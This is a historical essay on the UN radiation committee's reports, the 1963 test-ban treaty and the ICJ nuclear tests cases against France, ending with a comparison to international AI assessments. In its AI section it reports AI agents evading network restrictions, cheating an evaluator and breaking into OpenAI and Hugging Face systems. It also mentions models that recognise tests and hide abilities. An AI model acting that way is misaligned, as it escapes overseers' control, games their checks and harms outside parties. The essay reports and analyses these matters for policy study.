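The Senate was more interested in weapons than in fallout. The U.S. Senate's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records hearings on disarmament and the test-ban talks from the previous Congress, held mainly to examine the proposals from a military as well as a diplomatic point of view. Senators took much the same approach in August 1963. Teller told them that worldwide fallout at its existing level was not dangerous, and that the real harm came from frightening mothers out of giving their children milk. He opposed the treaty mainly because it would hold back weapons development.

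According to Burr and Montford, opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed the treaty in the Senate. The Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing and better means of monitoring other countries. None of these conditions would have reduced anyone's exposure to radiation. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

### Other reasons for a treaty

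Kennedy had at least one motive he considered more important than fallout, which was to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. At a press conference in March 1963, he said that by the 1970s the United States might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and he called this the "greatest possible danger and hazard". Burr and Montford consider proliferation one of his central reasons for seeking a ban, and they consider China his greatest worry. Kennedy told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether the Soviets would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

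The Soviet Union feared that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, and it was alarmed by an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint allied control. By the summer of 1963 it was also quarrelling openly with China. Together with the Cuban crisis, these developments explain the timing of the agreement much better than the 1958 health report does. The Committee's second report, of September 1962, fits the timing better. It called more strongly for an end to tests, but some of its findings made fallout look less harmful.

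The five-year delay does not prove that the report had little effect, because evidence of harm can make governments want a ban without helping them agree on how to check compliance. The Soviet decision to resume testing is stronger evidence. Soviet scientists had endorsed the report, and Soviet diplomats had used it to argue that stopping the tests was imperative. Less than three years later, their government began the heaviest series of atmospheric tests in history. The United States, whose scientists had endorsed the same findings, followed in 1962, so the findings did not stop leaders on either side when they thought they needed atmospheric tests.

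Still, public anger about fallout made the treaty more useful even to leaders who were thinking mainly about power. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". This could embarrass China only if people in many countries cared about the tests. Kennedy's hope that a treaty would put pressure on other countries not to build weapons also depended on that concern.

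### Where historians disagree

Jacobson and Stein drew on interviews with Eisenhower, all three presidential science advisers involved, and many of the American scientists, including Teller. They present the treaty as the first major formal arms control agreement of the Cold War. In their opening chapter, they attribute the increasing American interest in controlling nuclear weapons first to the Soviet Union's growing ability to devastate the United States, and then to the prospect of more countries acquiring them.

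Higuchi gives fallout a larger part. In his view, the test ban began as an arms control measure and later became a way to check radioactive pollution as well. In *When We Began to Think Globally*, he points to the preamble, which makes an end to contamination one of the treaty's declared aims. Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi*, describe this interpretation of the treaty as wholly new.

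Higuchi makes the strongest claim for the Committee's influence, arguing that the changed understanding of fallout affected a series of decisions leading to the moratorium. The United States and Britain, he writes, used their superior research resources to steer the Committee toward a reassuring conclusion, but lost control as Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged them. The discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan made Asians look like victims of the nuclear-armed West. Soviet geneticists had a further reason to take part, because their work on radiation helped them against the followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had state backing.

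The American records of July and August 1958 support part of Higuchi's argument. Dulles did take the report into account, but as a source of criticism at an awkward moment, and Killian, the President's science adviser, explicitly denied that radiation was the problem. Still, the allies and neutral countries Dulles was afraid of losing may have objected to testing largely because of fallout, which would support Higuchi. The August memorandum fits both readings, since Dulles did not explain why those countries objected.

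Other historians differ about who turned the concern into policy. Robert Divine concentrates on the public debate in the United States, and Lawrence Wittner on the worldwide protest movement. Benjamin Greene emphasises the scientists who advised Eisenhower after 1957 and gave him an alternative to the views of Strauss and Teller. Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists were important in persuading Moscow. These accounts are largely compatible, but the United Nations report matters more if governments were listening to scientists than if they were responding to public pressure.

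Soviet records would help most in deciding between these explanations. Khrushchev repeatedly rejected a partial ban before accepting one in the early summer of 1963, and minutes or briefing papers from those months might show whether anyone mentioned health. One hint comes from Sakharov, who wrote in his memoirs that in 1962 he took a colleague's idea of reviving the partial ban to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, who promised to pass it on. Sakharov was worried about fallout, but he had made his own estimate of the harm before the Committee's report came out. His account also does not show why Khrushchev agreed to the ban.

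The drafting papers for the preamble would also help establish where its words about contamination came from. If a negotiator took them from paragraph 54 of the 1958 report, or from one of the General Assembly resolutions that followed it, the Committee would have contributed directly to a line of the treaty. If they came from a speech or an earlier draft with no such connection, their similarity to the report would be weak evidence of its influence.

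### If there had been no report

Without the report, the Geneva Conference of Experts would still have met in July 1958, since Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev had agreed to it for other reasons. Dulles would still have faced Soviet propaganda and worried allies. The moratorium would therefore probably have begun at about the same time. The Committee also had nothing to do with the later obstacles, such as the number of inspections and the shooting down of the U-2, or with the Cuban crisis. It is hard to see how the report changed what the treaty prohibits.

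Without the report, the argument over health would probably have gone differently. The United States would have cited its National Academy and the Soviet Union its own scientists, and each could have dismissed the other's numbers as propaganda. Countries such as India and Japan would have had less standing in the dispute. As it was, Western delegates in the General Assembly of 1958 rarely disputed that fallout did harm, and it would have been awkward to do so after their own scientists had signed the report. However, the agreed findings were less independent of the nuclear powers than they looked. Richards (2022), in *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, argues that experts connected with the AEC spread American ideas about acceptable exposure through the United Nations, and that much of the underlying data was secret.

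Richards also describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) might have done the work instead. In January 1954, two months before Castle Bravo, a report for the WHO concluded that a supranational organisation like the WHO should make binding rules to protect whole populations from radiation. American and Belgian members of the WHO's executive board strongly opposed this as an overreach, while its head, Marcolino Candau, thought the organisation had the authority to act. A WHO assessment might have gone further than the Committee did and set a limit on exposure from fallout. But the United States was the main funder of the WHO's technical assistance and regarded complaints about fallout as a political matter outside the WHO's purposes, so it would have had both the means and the motive to stop such a limit.

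## How the committee's findings were used after 1963

After the treaty, the Committee kept collecting measurements from governments, and its later reports contain a year-by-year record of fallout. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France, which had refused to join the treaty, at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. They used the Committee's reports as evidence.

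### Fallout after the treaty

An American and a British laboratory each ran a worldwide network of stations that analysed rain for strontium-90. Scientists averaged the results within each band of latitude and multiplied each average by the band's area. The table gives the totals in petabecquerels for selected years, using figures from the annex UNSCEAR published in 2000.

| Year | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere | World |
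|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 97.0 | 11.4 | 108 |
| 1964 | 61.3 | 15.6 | 76.9 |
| 1965 | 28.6 | 13.2 | 41.8 |
| 1966 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| 1967 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| 1968 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| 1971 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| 1973 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1976 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1980 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Worldwide deposition fell by 90 per cent in the four years after 1963, and from 1966 it was below the 1958 level of 33 petabecquerels. It peaked a year later in the Southern Hemisphere than in the Northern, where most of the tests had taken place, because the debris took time to cross the equator.

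Not all of this decline was due to the treaty. The three powers had stopped testing in the atmosphere by the end of December 1962, seven months before they signed. They had also stopped in 1958, and deposition fell by about two thirds between 1959 and 1960. But they then resumed testing, and by 1962 deposition was higher than before the moratorium. There was no similar resumption or rise after 1963. Nobody can calculate how much exposure the treaty prevented, because nobody knows how much the three powers would have tested without it.

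The amount of strontium-90 on the ground declined much more slowly. It stayed at about 460 petabecquerels from 1967 to 1972 because about 11 petabecquerels decayed each year, while new fallout added an average of 11.4 a year from 1967 to 1971. By 2000, about 250 petabecquerels remained.

### French and Chinese tests

From 1968 most of the new fallout came from countries that the treaty did not bind. China exploded 22 bombs in the atmosphere at Lop Nor, in its western desert, between 1964 and 1980. France, which had begun testing in Algeria, moved in 1966 to the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in French Polynesia and carried out 41 atmospheric tests there by 1974. These Chinese and French tests had a combined yield of 31 megatons, about an eighth of what the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded in 1961 and 1962.

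After governments published the dates and yields of their tests, the Committee used an atmospheric model to estimate each country's share of the fallout. China was the largest source in the Northern Hemisphere from 1968 to 1988, and France in the Southern Hemisphere from 1968 to 1976.

National laboratories had noticed the same thing at the time. According to Hansard (1970), the record of the British Parliament, a single Chinese explosion in December 1968 accounted for about 70 per cent of the long-lived radioactivity over the United Kingdom the following summer. In New Zealand, strontium-90 rose by about half in 1969, and the director of the country's National Radiation Laboratory blamed the French tests, especially those of 1968. The levels were still a small fraction of the permissible ones, so a newspaper headlined its story *No Health Hazard From Radioactive Fallout*.

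UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1977) estimated that tests from 1971 to 1975 had raised the dose commitment from all atmospheric tests by only about 2 per cent in the Northern Hemisphere and 6 per cent in the Southern.

### What Australia and New Zealand claimed

Australia began its case on 9 May 1973, after France had refused to promise that it would stop. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) lists its claims:

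- Australia and its people had a right, in common with all others, to be free from atmospheric tests by any country.
- Fallout that landed in Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation.
- By interfering with ships and aircraft and polluting the ocean, France infringed the freedom of the high seas.

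New Zealand filed a parallel case, in which it objected to any French nuclear test in the region that produced fallout.

The second claim did not depend on how many people fallout would harm. If a country has the right to decide what enters its territory, any fallout deposited there without its consent violates that right, however small the dose. Scientists only had to establish that French debris had reached Australia, and Australia's monitoring stations had done so. The Committee had remarked in 1958 that people could not control their exposure to fallout, and Australia's claim made much the same point in terms of a legal right.

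Australia also asked the Court to order France to stop atmospheric testing until the judges decided the case. Australia had to show that further tests might do irreparable damage in the meantime, so the effects on health became relevant.

### How the two governments used the dose estimates

The Government of Australia's *Request for the Indication of Interim Measures of Protection* (1973) summarised all six of the Committee's main reports and called them objective statements of scientific fact. It noted that both Australia and France had belonged to the Committee since it began. It drew two themes from the reports: that nuclear tests were an important source of contamination, and that the long-term effects of low doses were uncertain.

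The lawyers relied mainly on the General Assembly for the view that the tests should stop. The Assembly had received the Committee's reports and then called repeatedly for an end to testing, most recently by 105 votes to 4. The lawyers inferred that the Assembly thought the science justified this demand. But they also quoted the Committee's own statement of 1962 that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit mankind.

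Australia used the Committee's methods to calculate the dose commitment to its population from the French tests of 1966 to 1972. The whole body would receive 5 to 6 millirad (about the same in millirem), and the bone marrow 11 to 12. The thyroid would receive 110 to 125 millirad in children under two, mostly because of iodine-131 in milk, and 14 to 18 in everyone else.

The whole-body dose was about what people receive from natural sources in three weeks. It was so low partly because the debris usually took a long, indirect route. Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville (2021), in *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls*, describe a typical test whose main cloud blew east, passed South America after 5 days and Africa after 10, and reached Australia after 14. By then about 70 per cent of the iodine-131 had decayed.

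France could defend its tests without disputing such figures. In a diplomatic note of February 1973, it cited Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which had reported from 1967 to 1972 that fallout from the French tests did not endanger the health of Australians. France argued that without proven damage it had broken no rule of international law. It added that if Australia meant France had exceeded some limit on radioactive pollution, it was hard to see which rule set that limit.

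The Australian government replied that its advisers had assessed each series of tests separately and compared it mainly with natural radiation. They had never added up the effects of all the series. The government therefore turned to a report that the Australian Academy of Science had written at the prime minister's request. Assuming that harm is proportional to dose, the Academy estimated that the French tests held by then could cause one case of thyroid cancer and one to four other cancers a year in Australia, as well as 50 to 100 deaths or disabilities from mutations over all later generations.

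This repeated the argument of the 1950s, and the Academy's report could support either side. It warned that there might be a threshold, and that the increase in disease would probably be too small to detect. France could fairly call such an effect negligible, and could have cited the Committee's comparisons with natural radiation in support.

Australia replied that uncertainty was a reason to stop. Nobody could predict where the fallout from a given test would go. After the test of 12 September 1966, for example, the wind unexpectedly carried debris west instead of east. Doctors also could not tell which cancers fallout had caused, so a rule requiring proof of damage would have been almost impossible to satisfy, even if the Academy's estimates were right.

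Later research mostly supports France on the size of the doses. Drozdovitch and his co-authors found that people outside French Polynesia received less radiation from the tests than from natural sources, and that the tests were very unlikely to have measurably affected their health. They put the thyroid doses of children in these countries below 100 millirad. Australia's figure for infants was slightly higher, probably because it added up the doses from seven years of tests, while any one child was an infant for only a year or two of that time.

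### The order of June 1973

France did not appear in court and maintained that the Court had no jurisdiction, because in 1966 France had excluded disputes about national defence from the cases it would accept. Australia relied on a 1928 treaty, which France considered defunct. The judges found Australia's arguments on jurisdiction plausible enough for an interim order and left a final answer for later.

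In their only sentence on the danger from fallout, the judges observed that the information before them, including the Committee's reports from 1958 to 1972, "does not exclude the possibility that damage to Australia might be shown" and might be irreparable. The 1958 working paper had described its highest totals in a similar way, as numbers that could not be ruled out. This finding was too weak to prove that fallout had injured anyone, but it was enough for a temporary order, which only has to prevent damage that a later judgment could not undo.

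On 22 June 1973, the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 to tell France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It issued a similar order in New Zealand's case. Australia had asked for a halt to all atmospheric testing, but the judges protected only its claim about its own territory. They saw no need to protect the more general right to be free from tests, or the freedom of the seas. They said the order did not prejudge their jurisdiction or the merits of the case.

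France began its next series a month later, on 21 July. It exploded twelve more bombs in the atmosphere in 1973 and 1974.

### Why the Court could rely on the reports

The judges did not explain why they cited the Committee, but its membership and mandate may have been the reason. French scientists had helped write its reports, and France had joined in adopting them, so it could hardly dismiss them as Australian propaganda. France could accept the reports because they contained no finding that testing was unlawful. In 1958 it had voted against the Soviet proposal to demand an immediate end to the tests, and it would probably have rejected a report that made that demand. Australia would then have had to rely on a majority view that France had opposed.

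The Committee had not said whether a country may send small amounts of radiation across a border, which also helped the judges. They could accept what it had written about radiation without deciding that question. If the Committee had answered it in its reports, the Court could not have cited them in an interim order without appearing to take sides.

However, this case is only a weak test of the argument. France did not appear, so nobody challenged the evidence in court, and the judges needed it to show very little. They mentioned the reports only as part of the information before them and might have reached the same result from the Academy's estimates alone.

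The Committee also had only limited data from France. According to Drozdovitch and colleagues, France reported its measurements regularly, but only in summary for national security reasons, which damaged their credibility. It did not declassify the original reports until 2013. The lack of detail mattered less for Australia and New Zealand, which together tested milk for iodine-131 almost 7,000 times between 1966 and 1974.

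The secrecy mattered most in French Polynesia, where doses were generally highest. After a test on 17 July 1974, people in Tahiti received thyroid doses at least 20 times as high as those in Fiji, Samoa, Tonga and the Cook Islands. The claim that the Court had protected did not cover the Tahitians, because it concerned fallout that one country deposits on another, and Tahiti was French.

In November 1973, while the case was pending, the General Assembly also asked the Committee for a special report, and in December it noted with concern that there had been additional fallout since the previous report, according to a resolution in the case file of the International Court of Justice. It also decided to add up to five members to the Committee. One of the new members was Peru, which lay in the path of the clouds from French nuclear tests. In 1968, infants there had received a higher thyroid dose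 from milk than infants in Tahiti.

### How the case ended

In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would stop atmospheric testing in the Pacific after that year's series and test underground instead. On 20 December the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these public statements legally bound France. It concluded by 9 votes to 6 that Australia had obtained what it wanted and that there was nothing left to decide. It ended New Zealand's case in the same way.

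The Court therefore never ruled on whether fallout too slight to cause detectable illness violates another country's rights. Two judges explained separately why they would not have decided for Australia. Sture Petrén of Sweden found no rule of customary law against atmospheric tests that send fallout into other countries. André Gros of France objected that Australia, where Britain had exploded twelve of its bombs, had approved of earlier American and British tests and taken part in them.

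## What the case suggests for scientific assessments of AI

Two international efforts now do for artificial intelligence (AI) roughly what the Committee did for radiation. They summarise the evidence for governments and do not recommend policies. They are the United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

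### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. According to Minkara, of the UN information centre in Washington, their terms began on 12 February 2026. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, whereas in 1955 the Assembly excluded mainland China from the Committee's work.

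The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and can add shorter thematic briefs. The resolution also limits the Panel to the non-military domain. The Committee was less restricted, because it could estimate the harm from weapons tests.

The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs of the second are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI internationally. This gives the Panel a formal but indirect way to get its findings into a text that governments negotiate.

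The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may not have good evidence of a risk until it is too late to act on it. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments advice that the Panel could not, telling them "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

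The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It examined events between May and July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were undergoing cybersecurity training and evaluation at OpenAI. The agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when it might happen. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. A second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, followed in November.

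As in 1958, the press turned findings into advice. A UN News story reprinted by Global Issues carries the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The headline had some basis, since one Panel member, Qinghua Lu, said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

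The Committee's members avoided the word "should" when they mentioned nuclear tests in paragraph 54. The Panel was less careful in its preliminary report, where it called regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option" for holding it. This is close to a recommendation, and the United Nations has its own interest in the matter.

The choice of explanation can also favour one policy over another. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel should have treated the break-in as a failure of corporate oversight, not mainly as a failure of the model's goals. Their explanation supports holding the company liable, whereas the Panel's supports better training methods. The Panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity,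 but it called the agents' goals the graver concern.

### The International AI Safety Report

The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. The governments at the Bletchley summit had asked for the series. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task) and ways to make it safer. According to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*, Bengio's report makes no specific policy recommendations.

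The two assessments are not independent. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its findings, including one about how much safety testing depends on developers' goodwill. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as it was with the American and British radiation reports of 1956.

Both are useful despite the overlap. Before the Panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single assessment could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. An assessment limited to peer-reviewed research, for example, has to leave out the most current information, which companies hold privately. Carnegie therefore favoured several complementary assessments.

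### Effects on negotiations so far

No public international agreement on AI is known to be based on either assessment. The closest candidate is an arrangement between the United States and China, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. In the sentences quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither government mentions the Panel or the Safety Report. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

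The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that they made no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

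The Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident four days before the announcement. In it, the members noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Both are reasons to have such a channel. But American and Chinese officials could read about the break-in without the Panel's help, so the timing is only weak evidence that the Panel had any influence.

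The lack of a public reference to a report is also weak evidence that the report had no influence. Eisenhower did not mention the Committee's report when he offered to suspend tests in 1958, and the best evidence that it mattered to his government is a memorandum of what Dulles said in private. Comparable government records from 2026 are not public.

### Published comparisons with the Committee

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest published comparison between the Panel and UNSCEAR. It describes the Committee as a template for later scientific bodies, and argues that the Committee has kept its authority for nearly seventy years because it assesses radiation and leaves safety standards to others. The paper also lists the Committee's limitations: it depends on others to act on its findings, it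 cannot weigh the benefits of a technology, only 31 countries can now take part, and it responds slowly to new issues.

They recommend that the AI Panel keep the same separation between assessment and policy but report faster. They also want it to draw on knowledge inside companies, where most AI research happens, without creating conflicts of interest. They believe earlier panels never fully faced this problem, because most of the science those panels assessed came from universities and public institutions.

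Velasco is head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so she is not a detached judge of its design. She and her co-authors do not discuss the test-ban negotiations, in which the separation helped the members agree but also let both sides quote the Committee in their favour. They also describe the Committee's members as independent experts, although in 1955 the United States insisted that the scientists represent their governments.

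Their best evidence against prescribing policy is an assessment of the world's agriculture that more than 400 experts carried out between 2005 and 2008. The experts favoured farming methods based on ecology and criticised industrial agriculture. Countries including the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

Other writers compare the Panel mainly with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, while too little can make its findings irrelevant. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the report fails to show the Panel is independent of either industry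 or states. Before the Assembly chose a design, the *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, drawing on examples from nuclear proliferation and civil aviation as well as climate. The Assembly chose a single panel of individuals instead.

None of these writers is known to have compared measuring AI with measuring fallout, or to have asked how the 1963 treaty could inform an AI agreement. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the two histories, not published findings.

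### What outsiders can measure

Any country could measure strontium-90 in its own rain without permission from the country that had exploded the bomb. Scientists in Japan, Sweden and New Zealand all measured the isotope in the same units and could check American or Soviet statements against their own samples.

Much less of AI is open to outsiders in this way. According to the Panel, the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Outsiders can test a released model and examine one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download. They cannot normally test a model that a company uses only internally.

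AI tests also go out of date. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent in 2026. The best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Once the best models score near 100 per cent, researchers can no longer use the test to distinguish between them and have to write a new one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. UNSCEAR's record of strontium-90, by contrast, uses the same quantity throughout.

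Strontium-90 also decays at the same rate whether or not it is being measured, whereas some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that such a model could hide a dangerous ability, either on instruction or on its own.

The contrast is only partial, because in 1958 much of the data came from the nuclear powers, and the specialists knew much less about the harm from fallout than about the fallout itself. But for AI, scientists have no agreed equivalent of either the dose or the number of illnesses a given dose causes.

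### Contained tests and released products

Fallout was an unwanted by-product of nuclear tests, so governments could move the tests underground and keep most of the military benefit. The risk from AI often comes from the same ability that makes the product valuable, which makes it harder for a company to remove the risk and still sell the product. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws.

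The OpenAI incident is an exception, and the closest AI has come to fallout. A company was testing its agents, and the effects reached an outside organisation that had not agreed to take part. A rule for such cases could resemble the treaty's rule on underground explosions, which allows a test of any size if the debris stays inside the country. Companies could test powerful agents but would have to keep them away from other people's systems. Such a rule would also fit the view of critics such as Tucker and colleagues, who see the break-in as a failure of oversight.

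Such a rule would cover only part of the problem. AI companies test models in order to release them, whereas governments never intended to sell the bombs they tested. Containment would not prevent customers from misusing a model after its release. It also may not work on a more capable agent that looks for ways out, while radioactive debris follows the same physics however large the bomb.

### Governments, companies and the pace of change

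Three governments carried out nearly all the tests before 1963, and each controlled its own programme. In AI, private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The number of governments that would have to agree is still small, although private development makes an agreement look much harder. According to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 of the notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent.

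An agreement between two governments could therefore cover about nine tenths of that computing power. The treaty is a precedent for states accepting responsibility for private activity, since it requires each party to prohibit and prevent explosions anywhere under its control, whoever causes them.

France and China stayed outside the treaty, but their atmospheric tests in the 1960s and 1970s added relatively little fallout. A country or company outside an AI agreement could matter more, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The developer cannot then withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

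The pace of change is a bigger difference. The Committee took more than two years to write its first comprehensive report and another four to publish its second. In one study that the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between annual reports, and more than 100 times as long over the four years between the Committee's reports.

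The Panel can partly make up for this with thematic briefs. It published the one on OpenAI about two months after the incident, as an advance unedited version. Some conclusions also last longer than the figures behind them. The Committee greatly overestimated how long debris stayed in the stratosphere, but its statement that ending the contamination would benefit health did not depend on that number. The Panel's finding that nobody has a reliable method of keeping control over highly autonomous systems could remain useful after every test score in its report is out of date, as long as nobody finds one.

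### Whether the precedent transfers

Supporters of AI assessments could reasonably argue that the Committee's main contribution was the agreement among scientists from rival countries that fallout did harm, or at least might. Their governments then found it awkward to say otherwise, even though estimates of the harm varied enormously. On this view, AI scientists need a few plain findings that the American and Chinese governments would find hard to dismiss, but they don't need to agree on the probability of a disaster.

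There are some signs that this could happen. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, repeats the Panel's warning about safeguards almost unchanged. But the problem it describes was at two American companies, so reporting it did China no harm. A similar report on an incident at a Chinese company would be better evidence.

The Panel's findings also commit governments less than the Committee's did. The Committee's members voted as representatives of their countries, which made its reports harder for those countries to disown. The Panel's members speak only for themselves, and its preliminary report states that no member has to endorse every point. Speaking for themselves protects members from political pressure, but it also allows a government to ignore a finding that its own citizens helped write.

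The argument against treating the Committee's report as a precedent for AI is that the treaty depended on conditions the Committee did not create. Governments gave up the tests that they could detect from abroad and did not need militarily. Training an AI model leaves no radioactive debris for other countries to detect. If the Committee's report had only a modest effect when conditions favoured a treaty, a similar report on AI should have less.

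This argument gives more reason to doubt that a treaty will follow than to oppose an assessment. It also suggests that AI lacks a counterpart to the Conference of Experts, which studied how to detect violations of a test ban. The General Assembly did not specifically ask the Panel how one country could check another's compliance with an agreement. The United States and China might take up the question in their dialogue, since it covers testing and incidents. But the two governments have not published a definition of a serious AI incident, whereas the experts in 1958 discussed explosions of one and five kilotons.

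### An AI counterpart to strontium-90 in milk

Strontium-90 in milk was a powerful measure because scientists agreed on how to detect it, any competent laboratory could check the result, and parents understood why it mattered. It also showed exposure years before anyone could fall ill. An AI measure would need similar qualities. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), the Panel needs a way to evaluate risk that it can repeat each year. Choosing a method is difficult because a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already contains 1,600 AI risks.

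Computing power is the easiest candidate measure to express in agreed units, and outsiders can partly estimate it from chip purchases and the size of data centres. But it is closer to a bomb's yield in megatons than to the amount of strontium in milk, because it means little to most people and does not show how much harm a model could do.

The number of serious incidents would mean more to the public. The OECD and MIT keep incident databases, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Outsiders can sometimes confirm an incident because they are the victims, as Hugging Face was. However, the count may rise only because more people are using AI or reporting problems. It also measures harm that has already happened, whereas strontium measurements gave advance warning.

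A better counterpart might be how often a model breaks a safety rule in a standard set of tasks. For example, a laboratory could give an agent a thousand ordinary jobs, each with one clear prohibition, and count the violations. The result would be a single number that most people could understand, and any country could repeat the test on a model sold there.

Countries could also run the test in their own languages. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, test questions written with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages and circumstances. People in Minnesota and Wales wanted to know about fallout in their own milk, not the world average, and speakers of Swahili or Tigrinya have the same reason to want results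 for their own languages.

Laboratories would have to keep the questions private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. They could keep the results comparable by publishing the method and writing new questions each year. They would still miss unreleased models, and they would need a way to tell whether a model behaved differently because it had recognised the test.

Rare failures would be the hardest to find. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a laboratory that ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. If a billion people each had one conversation a week with the model, about 10,000 of them would receive such an answer every week. As with fallout, a small individual risk adds up across the world's population. But AI researchers have no counterpart to the linear no-threshold assumption that would let them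 predict rare failures from common ones. They would therefore need data on how people use the models, and developers hold most of that data.
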